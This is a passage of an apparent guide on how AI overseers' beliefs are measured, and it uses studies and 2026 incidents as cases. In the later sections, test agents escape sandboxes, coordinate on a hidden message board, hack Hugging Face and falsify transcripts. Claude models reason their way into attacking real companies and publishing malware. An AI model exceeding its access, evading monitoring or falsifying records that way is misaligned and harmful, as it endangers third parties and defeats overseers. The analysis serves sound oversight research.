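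| Agency head | Whether the model works under the current rules | The test results from before launch still apply | Keeps the model in use after the rules change | Error rates since the change |
| Data-protection authority | Whether the scores depend on a protected characteristic | Deleting the ethnicity field prevented this | Does not audit the agency | Error rates for different groups of claimants |

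## Measure what overseers believe about the AI system

To find out whether overseers hold the wrong beliefs listed in a hazard analysis, the analyst has to measure both what they believe and what is true, and the second is often harder. The benefits agency could ask all its caseworkers in an afternoon how often the model's flags are right. To check their answers, it would need someone to determine independently which flagged households were eligible, including those that never appealed.

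*On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) discussed the prospects and limits of the search for mental models before modern AI existed. An analyst can ask people what they believe, ask them to predict what the system will do, or infer their beliefs from what they do, but each method misses something.

### Ask people directly

An interview is a good start when the analyst does not yet know which mistakes to look for. Questions about particular cases tend to reveal more than general ones. Asking the caseworker whether she trusts the flags will get an opinion, but if the interviewer has her go through the last claim she suspended and say what would have changed her mind, she may mention the tax records that she thinks the score is based on. In a think-aloud protocol, she says what she is thinking as she works through real or realistic claims, so the analyst doesn't have to rely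 on her memory.

Psychologists disagree about how much verbal reports can prove. *Verbal Reports in Psychological Investigations* (Praetorius and Duncan, 1986) traces the dispute back to the introspectionism of Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology. Experienced people do many things without putting them into words, and talking while they work may make them more careful than usual. An interviewer can also plant a belief by asking about it. A person may also have one picture of a system for routine work and another for recovering from an error. An interview about routine work would then reveal little about the picture they use when something goes wrong.

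A questionnaire takes less work and lets the analyst compare many people. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used a short one with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a video on how to use an assistant, and half watched a longer one that also explained how it works. They then answered seven questions, including whether the assistant filters the language model's suggestions before showing them. On that question, 79% of the people who saw the longer video answered correctly, compared with 21% of the others.

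The same quiz shows how a questionnaire can mismeasure what people believe. Five of the 24 people who had seen the longer video failed an easy question about whether the assistant uses AI, while everyone in the other group got it right. Interviews later confirmed that all participants knew it did. The researchers had phrased the question in the negative and think some people misread it. They also scored "I do not know" the same as a wrong answer. The distinction matters for oversight because a caseworker who knows she doesn't understand where a score comes from can ask about it.

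People may also sincerely describe a rule that they do not follow. In this experiment, some of the assistant's suggestions contained deliberate spelling and grammar mistakes. Most participants said afterwards that they had noticed the mistakes and had avoided or corrected the faulty suggestions. Judging from the logs, some people probably accepted faulty suggestions without correcting them, but nobody reported doing so. People also keep up precautions that they know to be pointless, because the precautions take little effort and save them from thinking. An analyst therefore needs more than a person's own account to learn which belief guides their actions.

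### Ask for predictions, case by case

A more exact method is to show the overseer a series of cases and ask how likely the system is to get each one right. She does not have to put her belief into words, and the analyst can compare her estimates with the system's actual results. If she answers before seeing the output, her estimate reflects only what she believes about the system and the case. If she answers afterward, it also depends on how well she can spot a mistake in that output, and so on her own knowledge of the subject. By asking at both points, the analyst can separate her beliefs about the system from her ability to check its output.

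The method does not show why an overseer holds a belief. It also makes her stop and think about the system's reliability, which she may never do on a busy day, so the results may make her judgment look better than it usually is.

The basic measure is the gap between the accuracy the overseer predicts and the accuracy the system achieves. This gap can be small overall even when the overseer's predictions are well off for each type of case. Suppose the benefits agency also uses a program that reads payslips and fills in each household's income. It is right on 97% of easy files, where one employer pays a regular wage, and on 65% of hard ones, where there are several employers or irregular hours. Easy files make up 80% of the total, so overall accuracy is 0.80 × 97% + 0.20 × 65% = 90.6%. The caseworker expects the program to be right 90% of the time on every kind of file.

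| Type of file | Share of files | Actual accuracy | Expected accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 97% | 90% | 7 points too low |
| Hard | 20% | 65% | 90% | 25 points too high |
| All | 100% | 90.6% | 90% | 0.6 points too low |

Her estimate of the total number of errors is almost exactly right, because her two mistakes cancel out. She expects 100 errors in 1,000 files, and the program makes 94. But she expects 80 of them in the easy files and 20 in the 200 hard ones, when the real numbers are 24 and 70. If she has time to check 200 files carefully, she will find about 19 errors by picking files at random and 70 by checking the hard ones. Telling her the program's true overall accuracy would not help, since she nearly knows it already.

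The loss scenarios can help the analyst decide which types of case to separate, and the overseer should be able to recognise each type from the information she has. There must also be enough cases of each type. A random sample of 100 payslip files would contain only about 20 hard ones, and an accuracy figure based on 20 files has a margin of error of about 21 points, nearly as large as the gap the analyst is looking for. With 200 hard files, the margin falls to about 7 points. It makes sense to include more hard cases than would occur naturally and adjust for this when calculating the overall figure.

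Few overseers will make 200 predictions, but several can share the work if the analyst measures the beliefs of the group rather than of each person. Another option is item response theory, which examiners use to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) applies it to beliefs about AI systems.

### Measure whether they can tell right outputs from wrong ones

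An overseer can also know how accurate a system is and still be unable to tell which of its outputs are wrong. The usual measure of how well an overseer can tell right outputs from wrong ones is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that the overseer had more confidence in a randomly chosen right output than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

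The caseworker who says 90% for every payslip file scores 0.5. A colleague who says 97% for easy files and 65% for hard ones scores 0.80, although she knows nothing about any individual file beyond its type. A third caseworker who says 70% for easy files and 40% for hard ones also scores 0.80, because she ranks the files in the same order, but she underestimates the program by 27 and 25 points and would waste a lot of time on checks. The analyst therefore needs to measure both how well caseworkers rank the files and how far their estimates are from the program's actual accuracy.

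Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used both in experiments with 301 people in the United States, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions came from multiple-choice exams and trivia quizzes, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from probabilities that the model assigned to its possible answers and that participants never saw.

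People who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations did not convey it. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", and more confident when it was long. The extra length did not help them pick out the right answers: their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of the model's confidence. This should worry people who approve long reports written by AI systems.

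The overconfidence is harder to interpret than the poor discrimination. Steyvers and colleagues chose their questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so hard questions were far more common than in the original sets, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who correctly estimated the models' accuracy on the original sets would have looked overconfident on this one, just as the caseworker would if an analyst showed her mostly hard files. Most participants also lacked expert knowledge of the subjects, and specialists might recognise more of the wrong answers.

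Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses where the wording of the explanation happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, on questions where the model was right 39% of the time. They knew more about when to doubt the model but had no better answer to give instead. In control terms, their process model had improved without improving their control actions. An overseer who could refer doubtful cases to a specialist could have made use of the improved process model.

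The study measured calibration by sorting estimates into bands by stated confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy in each band. This would be a mistake for most analysts of oversight. The caseworker who always says 90% would have all her estimates in one band, and her error would come out at 0.6 points, whereas sorting by type of case shows the 25-point gap on hard files.

### Infer beliefs from what people check

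Records of what overseers do are often easy to get. Software may log which files a caseworker opens, how long she spends on them and when she overrules the system. But her actions depend on what she stands to lose as well as what she believes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by using a game in which they set what players could lose.

Players on an online labour platform judged whether each object on an assembly line was defective. They could accept a recommendation from an AI called Marvin or press a button that always gave the correct answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. A player who thinks Marvin has a probability *p* of being right expects to earn 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents by accepting, which is positive only when *p* is above 80%.

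So a player who accepts, and who wants to earn as much as possible, believes that Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. A player who presses the button thinks the chance is lower, but it could be 79% or 10%. Each action shows only whether the player's belief is above or below a threshold. To find that threshold at the benefits agency, the analyst would have to know how long a check takes the caseworker and what consequences a mistake would have for her. If she must close thirty cases a day, she might skip a check even when she thinks an error is quite likely, and she would look confident in the log.

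Logs can also misrepresent what happened to an output. In the writing experiment, a participant described accepting a suggestion and then deleting the part that was wrong. Someone who only counted acceptances would mistake this for a failure of oversight.

### How people learn where a system fails

Bansal and colleagues designed their game to study the error boundary, the division between the cases an AI system gets right and those it gets wrong. They chose at random what made an object defective, so no player could become an expert on defects. Players could do well only by learning when Marvin, the game's AI system, was wrong. Marvin might be wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Each version of the game had 25 players.

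One player's record shows how her belief developed. After an expensive mistake, she learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. She later learned to overrule it on the blue ones too, then made another mistake on a red one. Only about halfway through the game did she start to distrust its advice on all small circles. Her early belief was too narrow, so she accepted wrong advice. A player whose belief was too broad, and who distrusted Marvin on every small object, would have overruled it needlessly on the small squares.

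Players earned less when the rule for Marvin's errors was more complicated, such as "red squares and small circles", and generally when the objects had more visible features. Irregular errors were the largest obstacle. Players still made better choices as the game went on when Marvin erred on only 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule and never on the rest. But when Marvin erred on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of the rest, the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to 50%.

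These results probably make learning look easier than it is. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who were not really trying, but this may also have excluded some who tried and failed. Players also found out immediately whether each choice was right. The payslip program makes errors on both hard files (35%) and easy ones (3%), and the caseworker hardly ever hears about them, so she probably won't work out the two rates from experience. An update can also move the boundary between hard and easy files after she has learned it.

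Few researchers have followed up the comparison. *Navigating AI Errors*, a human-factors paper from July 2026, still reports little prior research on how different patterns of AI error affect the people who work with AI systems.

### How people generalise from a few answers

Many overseers form a view of an AI system from far fewer cases than the players saw. A manager may watch one demonstration before deciding where to use the system. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured what people conclude from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such pairs of estimates on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning.

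For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that seemed likely to produce a change, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when one would occur. Its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. So people's conclusions follow patterns that an analyst could try to anticipate. The trained model predicts a 46% chance that a wrong answer will change someone's belief, compared with 32% for a right answer.

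These patterns of inference suit people better than they suit language models. Participants who saw Llama 2 calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. Others saw it keep track of soccer players as they swapped positions, but it failed on a nearly identical problem. A person who could do the first task in each pair could reasonably be expected to do the second.

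Vafa and colleagues show why this can make a more capable system perform worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. Users of the first soon see its limits and give it only arithmetic, which it gets right. Users of the second see it solve difficult calculus problems and give it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, it gets a third of the questions wrong.

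The evidence that this happened with real models in 2024 is weaker than the argument. Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models by how well people's beliefs matched their performance. GPT-4, the most capable, came first when the scoring assumed users would rely on a model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right, but last when the threshold was 99%. At 99%, however, the eight scores ran only from 0.379 to 0.392, a narrow range for estimates based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The test also used BERT's predictions of what people would believe. Participants judged unnamed models from one answer, while a caseworker sees the same system every day.

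### Knowing how a system works

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI system to overseers improves their oversight, as one would expect if overseers need a correct process model. The results leaned towards worse oversight instead. After the videos and the quiz, participants had up to 20 minutes to write a job cover letter. The assistant showed up to five suggestions at a time, and two of every five contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake.

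People who had learned how the assistant worked did better on the quiz overall. Yet 22.6% of the suggestions they accepted contained a mistake, compared with 14.6% in the group that had learned only how to use it, and their finished letters had more errors. Both groups were choosing with some care, since about 40% of suggestions picked at random would have contained a mistake.

The difference between the groups is not firmly established. For the share of accepted suggestions that were faulty, the *p*-value was 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For the number of faulty suggestions relative to the length of the letter, it was 0.015, but rose to 0.073 when the researchers controlled for participants' native language. Native language matters because the test involved spotting mistakes in English, and two thirds of the group with the shorter video were native English speakers, compared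 with 42% of the other group. In a pilot study with eight people, the better-informed group accepted fewer faulty suggestions, 11% against 22%.

The researchers suggest that understanding the assistant may have made people trust it too much. Another possibility is that the longer video taught the wrong thing. It explained how the assistant produces and filters suggestions, but the task required people to notice which suggestions were faulty. Similarly, a caseworker could learn exactly how the payslip program reads a document and still not know that it does badly with irregular hours. An analyst who tests only whether overseers can explain the system could give full marks to someone whose estimate for hard cases is off by 25 points.

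The experiment also limits what a wrong process model can explain. Both groups knew that the assistant made mistakes, and both tended to disagree when asked whether its suggestions were free of errors, so most people who accepted faulty suggestions cannot have done so because they believed it never erred. They may have missed a particular mistake or cared more about finishing the letter.

### Choose a measure for each belief

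For the benefits agency, the analyst can now choose a way to test each of the beliefs that the hazard analysis identified.

| Overseer | Belief to measure | How to measure it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Which records the score uses | Ask her to think aloud about a claim with a high score | The developer's list of inputs |
| Caseworker | How often the flags are wrong | Ask her to estimate the chance that each of a set of past flags was right | An independent review of the same claims |
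| Team manager | How many suspended households are eligible | Ask for a number and how the manager arrived at it | A review of a random sample of suspensions |
| Agency head | Whether the model works under the current rules | Ask for a prediction of its accuracy before and after the rules changed | Tests on claims from both periods |
| Data-protection authority | Whether the scores depend on a protected characteristic | Ask the responsible official to predict the error rate for different groups | The actual error rate for each group |

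In the earlier example, 60 of the month's 200 flags (30%) were right. A caseworker who gave each flag a 95% chance of being right would be 65 percentage points too high, an error large enough to see without careful statistics.

Questions can change beliefs, so the safest order is to look at existing logs first, then ask overseers for predictions without telling them how they did, and leave detailed interviews until last. The analyst should also tell them that their answers will not affect anyone's appraisal. Otherwise a caseworker may simply repeat the official policy that the flags are only advice.

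An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, so asking an overseer only whether it will succeed is too coarse. The overseer also needs to predict which files or accounts the agent will change, whether it will stop to ask for permission, and what it will do if something blocks it. She could correctly predict that an agent will finish nine tasks out of ten and still not know that it sometimes does so by deleting a colleague's work.

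## Check the beliefs of operators: drivers, remote supervisors and people running AI agents

Operators are the overseers closest to the process. They often have only seconds or minutes to act, and much of what they know about the process comes from the machine they supervise.

### Drivers

A partly automated car steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must still watch the road and take over when needed. She needs to know which functions are on, what the car cannot detect, and what it will do if she brakes or turns the wheel. Human-factors researchers call a mistake about which functions are on mode confusion. The operator believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another, and does what would be right in the mode she thinks is on. The pilots at Bangalore made this kind of mistake when their aircraft went into open descent.

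Suppose a car has one function that controls speed and another that steers. Braking switches off both, but turning the wheel switches off only the steering function, and a small grey icon replaces a green one. A driver swerves around a pothole, feels the car hold its speed, and concludes that both functions are still on. She relaxes her grip, and the car leaves its lane at the next bend. In hazard analysis terms, she omitted a control action, steering, that safety required. The car's speed had usually been good evidence about the steering function, because the two functions had been on or off together on most of her trips.

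Automation bias would lead this driver to rely on the car too much in general, whereas mode confusion would lead her to make the mistake after swerving but not after braking. An analyst could look for the second pattern in the car's records.

A driver can also know which functions are on but be wrong about what they can do. She may think, for example, that the steering function recognises the cones around roadworks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, has found a gap between what drivers expect of partly automated cars and what the cars can do. An analyst should ask about the two beliefs separately, because a driver who correctly answers "Is it steering now?" may still be wrong about "Would it steer around those cones?"

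Some drivers stop watching even though investigators can't identify a false belief that led them to do so. The operator of an Uber test car was looking at her phone when the car was involved in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) examines the crash as an instance of complacency.

### Remote supervisors

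The operator of a driverless car may be a person in a distant control room who helps when the car sends a request. To respond safely, she needs to know what is around the car, how the car has classified it, and what the car will do with her response. Much of this information comes from the car's software, which also determines when to send a request.

Suppose a car hits a cyclist at low speed and its software classifies the contact as a bump against the kerb. The remote supervisor receives a message that the car has hit a kerb, with a request to let it pull over. She agrees, which would be sensible after hitting a kerb but is dangerous with a person lying beside the car. Her process model is wrong because the message gave her the car's mistaken classification.

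Automation bias would have predicted her mistake if live video showed the cyclist and she read only the message. If she had only the message, she had no other information to ignore, and the cause was missing feedback. An investigator therefore needs to know what she could see when she agreed, including how old the picture was.

Experience will not necessarily make her better at this. Like the benefits manager who counted only successful appeals, she hears only about events the car flagged as problems, so after hundreds of requests she may conclude that the software is reliable.

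### People who run AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The person running it may approve each step or let the agent continue alone. She needs to predict what the agent will do, and to know what it can access and whether her instruction to stop will take effect in time.

A developer's belief about what a coding agent can access can go out of date as she approves more commands. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues modelled a coding agent inside a typical AI company, where a person must usually approve any command that is not on a pre-approved list. They found that public documents describe the list but not who writes it, and that code review covers individual changes rather than their cumulative effect. A developer who adds one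 harmless command a week could still think a year later that the agent's permissions are narrow. The researchers also questioned whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough for an agent that acts quickly. They reconstructed their example from published material, so it shows where a wrong belief could arise but not how many developers hold one.

Records of approvals and interruptions are as ambiguous as the caseworker's logs. A user who approves everything may be running the agent on a disposable copy. Another who interrupts often may have stopped approving each step and started watching the whole task more closely.

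The same language model can also behave very differently in different software. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes preliminary experiments on how often its models attacked computer systems outside the task during a hacking test. With the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the lighter set-up that its researchers use for testing. OpenAI ran these experiments on its own product after the incident, so they need independent confirmation. If the result holds, someone who has used Codex for months may understand how the model behaves there but badly misjudge how it behaves in a test. This is close to mode confusion, with the software around the model as the mode.

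### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards off to find out the full extent of the models' abilities.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without access to the public internet. But the agents had found one another and reached the internet. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to study what the agents did. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

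OpenAI had received signs of trouble for weeks. Its technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Testing continued |
| 27 June | After an alarm about suspicious network activity, responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
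| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software repository | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led to an investigation, which found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

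OpenAI's staff held different beliefs. In early August, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI researchers, the models had used the message board without the company's knowledge before the breach. The technical report, published three weeks later, shows that one team had seen the board in May and that responders had identified it in June. OpenAI adds that in early July, neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Both accounts can be true if "the company" means those leaders. "OpenAI" is therefore too large a box in an analyst's control structure, because some of the feedback existed but had not reached the people who could have taken the broadest action.

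The decision on 27 June is difficult to classify because OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff, who knew about the message board, let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts that day's alarm among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The staff may have believed that the agents could not get beyond the research network. They may also have thought that hacking was normal in a hacking test, much as the operators at Moerdijk thought their alarms were normal. Either belief would be a flaw in their process model.

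A third possibility is that they had no rule that required them to stop. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours trigger an escalation and who may pause a run. Teams that receive a page about a severe alarm must also pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the same people with the same beliefs might well have stopped the run in June. OpenAI evidently thinks its decision rules and division of authority needed changing, so a wrong belief is probably not the whole explanation.

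The restart in July is a clearer case. Staff found the compromise, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the repository. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt repository failed, as one would expect if the repair had worked. But on 8 July, the agents reached the internet again. The staff had correctly identified the weaknesses they repaired, but they misjudged how the process would respond, because the agents could find new ones. This is the fourth scenario from Barrett and colleagues, in which the overseer underestimates the AI.

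The inquiry on 17 July is the best evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed, because nobody has to infer the belief from an unsafe action. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its data, which staff who suspected their own agents would hardly have done. Hugging Face helped correct the belief. When OpenAI reported the credentials it had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which had also turned up the address of OpenAI's repository. By then, 12 days had passed since the agents regained internet access and 55 since they first obtained it.

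Automation bias would not have predicted the June decision. The bias makes people too ready to follow a tool, but in this case a monitoring tool raised a correct alarm and people decided against stopping. No one at OpenAI was accepting a recommendation from the agents, either.

Complacency is a better explanation. OpenAI monitored its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work, but concentrated on internal coding rather than research tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, as with the Tesla driver in Florida, a false belief could also explain the lack of monitoring, in this case that the sandbox was sealed. Complacency also does not explain why OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible victim.

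The belief that the agents could complete their tasks also deserved checking. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%) had never been solved by any model. Those tasks accounted for 93% of the ones the agents discussed on the message board. An agent trained to persist is much more likely to look for another way to get a passing score when its task is impossible. A test supervisor who knows only the agents' average behaviour on solvable tasks will not expect this.

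The agents had wrong beliefs too. According to METR, they thought an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Because of this belief, the agents looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Until someone reconciles the two findings, an overseer should be careful about treating a transcript as an independent record of what an agent did.

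METR has much stronger evidence about the agents than about the staff. Its team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts. The inquiry did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident, so nearly everything known about what the staff believed comes from OpenAI, which had received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general that same week.

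### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice network to find a hidden piece of information. The exercises took place in environments belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks.

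Anthropic's staff believed the environments had no internet connection, but the environments did have one. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the connection until July. The search began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day. It identified the three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so the false belief had lasted about three months.

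That estimate was itself too low. Anthropic later reported that its first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. While preparing material for METR in August, staff found a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

The staff's mistake became the models' mistake as well, because the test instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. A model that came across a real company's website had been given a reason to treat it as part of the exercise. The three models differed in what they did when they found evidence to the contrary:

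- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs. In all four, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and in two it then concluded that the company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop on that basis in any of them.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that the environment was simulated, partly because the computers' calendars gave the year as 2026.
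- An internal research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

A false belief about the network explains much of the second case but less of the first. Anthropic's view of its models changed accordingly. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in what the models try to do. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it named two alignment problems in addition to the operational one: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

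Anthropic also refers there to a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in that test too, but the testers had connected it deliberately. To prevent an incident like that, the people running the test need to know how the model behaves when it is connected, as well as whether the sandbox is sealed.

In the Irregular cases, transcripts and network logs contained the information that could have corrected the staff's belief. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards, using automated reviews. If it had checked a random tenth of the 141,006 runs, the chance of missing all six runs that contained breaches would have been 0.9⁶, or about 53%, even if its reviewers recognised every breach they saw. Finding no breaches in the sample would then have made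 the staff more confident in their false belief.

Automation bias does not explain the original error, because the belief that the environments were sealed came from a misunderstanding between two companies and no automated system had recommended it. The incomplete search in July may be an example of automation bias. If the staff concluded that there was nothing to find in the other transcripts because the AI agents had reported nothing about them, they made an error of omission. Anthropic, however, says it relied on that search because there were a great many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

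Human reviewers in Anthropic's training programme made the opposite mistake. Automated monitors flagged flaws in some of the environments used to train its models, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. To explain those dismissals, an analyst would want to know how often the reviewers thought the flags were wrong and how often they really were, since a general tendency to trust automation does not explain them.

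### Irregular, Meta and Google

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor Irregular says it had invented a business as the target of one exercise and believed that no real organisation had the same name. It says it typically checks for this, but the initial review missed the real website, which was not widely known. Even a thorough check can become outdated if someone later registers the name.

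The name would have done little harm if the environment had been sealed. Irregular says that the internet access was unintentional, but also that realistic tests sometimes require controlled access. It now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers to prevent further misunderstandings. This plan suggests the same kind of error as in the loss of the Titan/Centaur rocket. Time pressure may have contributed, because Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests.

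Irregular's staff had logs, but the logs were hard to interpret. In a hacking exercise, the models are supposed to attack things, and ordinary monitoring tools flag most of those attacks as suspicious. The real breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose a tool flags 10,000 runs, one of which involves a real company. A reviewer who dismisses every flag is right 99.99% of the time. She has good reason to believe the next flag is harmless, and automation bias would, if anything, make her take it more seriously. She lacks feedback that distinguishes attacks on the practice network from attacks on real companies.

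Irregular and Anthropic describe the scope of the problem differently. Irregular traces all the public disclosures by its customers to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. Anthropic writes that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The clash of names explains only the first of Anthropic's incidents, so an analyst should not treat it as the cause of the other two.

Meta acknowledged on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. According to Fortune, the contractor Irregular had inadvertently given the model access to the internet. If so, the people running Meta's test presumably thought the model had no internet access. Automation bias would not have predicted this mistake either, because Meta was relying on a contractor to set up the environment. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), like Anthropic,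 distinguishes the Meta and Anthropic incidents, which began with configuration errors, from the OpenAI incident, in which agents got past a barrier.

Google's case is the least certain. On his weblog, Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google had confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, during a test run by Irregular. The report identifies the outcome and the contractor, but not what Google's staff believed about the network or when they learned otherwise. They may have made the same mistake as Anthropic's staff. They may also have known that the model had internet access and expected it to stay within the exercise, which would be a wrong belief about the model rather than the sandbox. Without evidence of which it was, the case supports neither the process-model explanation nor automation bias.

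The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google also share a contractor, so they are not independent evidence of how often AI developers misjudge their test environments. OpenAI's case is separate. Checking the network settings before the test would probably have corrected the belief at Anthropic. But OpenAI's settings did block direct access to the internet, and the staff needed to know what their agents could do to get around the block.

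## Check the beliefs of clinicians

Clinicians usually have information about a patient that the software lacks. A doctor can ask how long a cough has lasted, or notice that someone looks much worse than an hour ago. When a program raises an alert or suggests a diagnosis, she has to decide how much it should change her own judgment. To do that well, she needs correct beliefs about five things.

| What the clinician must know | Example of a wrong belief |
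|---|---|
| How accurate the program is on local patients | The developer's figures also hold on her ward |
| Which cases it was not built for | A program tested on adults works equally well on teenagers |
| What data it has seen | The program that read the X-ray also read the patient's history |
| Whether it has changed | The alert is still the one she learned to ignore two years ago |
| What its silence means | No alert means that the program looked for the disease and did not find it |

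As with the payslip program, a good overall accuracy figure can hide the cases a program handles badly. Gitau develops software to classify bone marrow cells. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, an essay on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, Gitau (2026) explains that a program may do well on typical plasma cells, the cells that matter for the diagnosis, but fail on a variant that is most common in aggressive disease. Plasma cells may also make up only 1% to 15% of a sample. If they make up 5%, a program that misses half of them and gets everything else right is still 97.5% accurate.

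### What an alert means on a particular ward

Three numbers determine what an alert means. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom the program raises an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease for whom it stays silent. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease. Suppose a clinician expects 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity and 10% prevalence, but the true figures on her ward are 60%, 85% and 2%. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

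| | What she expects | What happens on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with an alert | 80 | 12 |
| Ill patients without an alert | 20 | 8 |
| Other patients with an alert | 90 | 147 |
| Other patients without an alert | 810 | 833 |
| Chance of disease after an alert | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 12 ÷ 159 = 7.5% |
| Chance of disease without an alert | 20 ÷ 830 = 2.4% | 8 ÷ 841 = 1.0% |

The clinician thinks a patient has nearly an even chance of disease after an alert, but more than nine in ten alerts are wrong. Most of her error comes from overestimating the disease's prevalence among her patients. If she knew the prevalence was 2% but still had the program's sensitivity and specificity wrong, she would put the chance after an alert at 14%. If she knew the true sensitivity and specificity but still assumed 10% prevalence, she would put it at 31%. An analyst who tested only her knowledge of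 the program would therefore miss her larger mistake.
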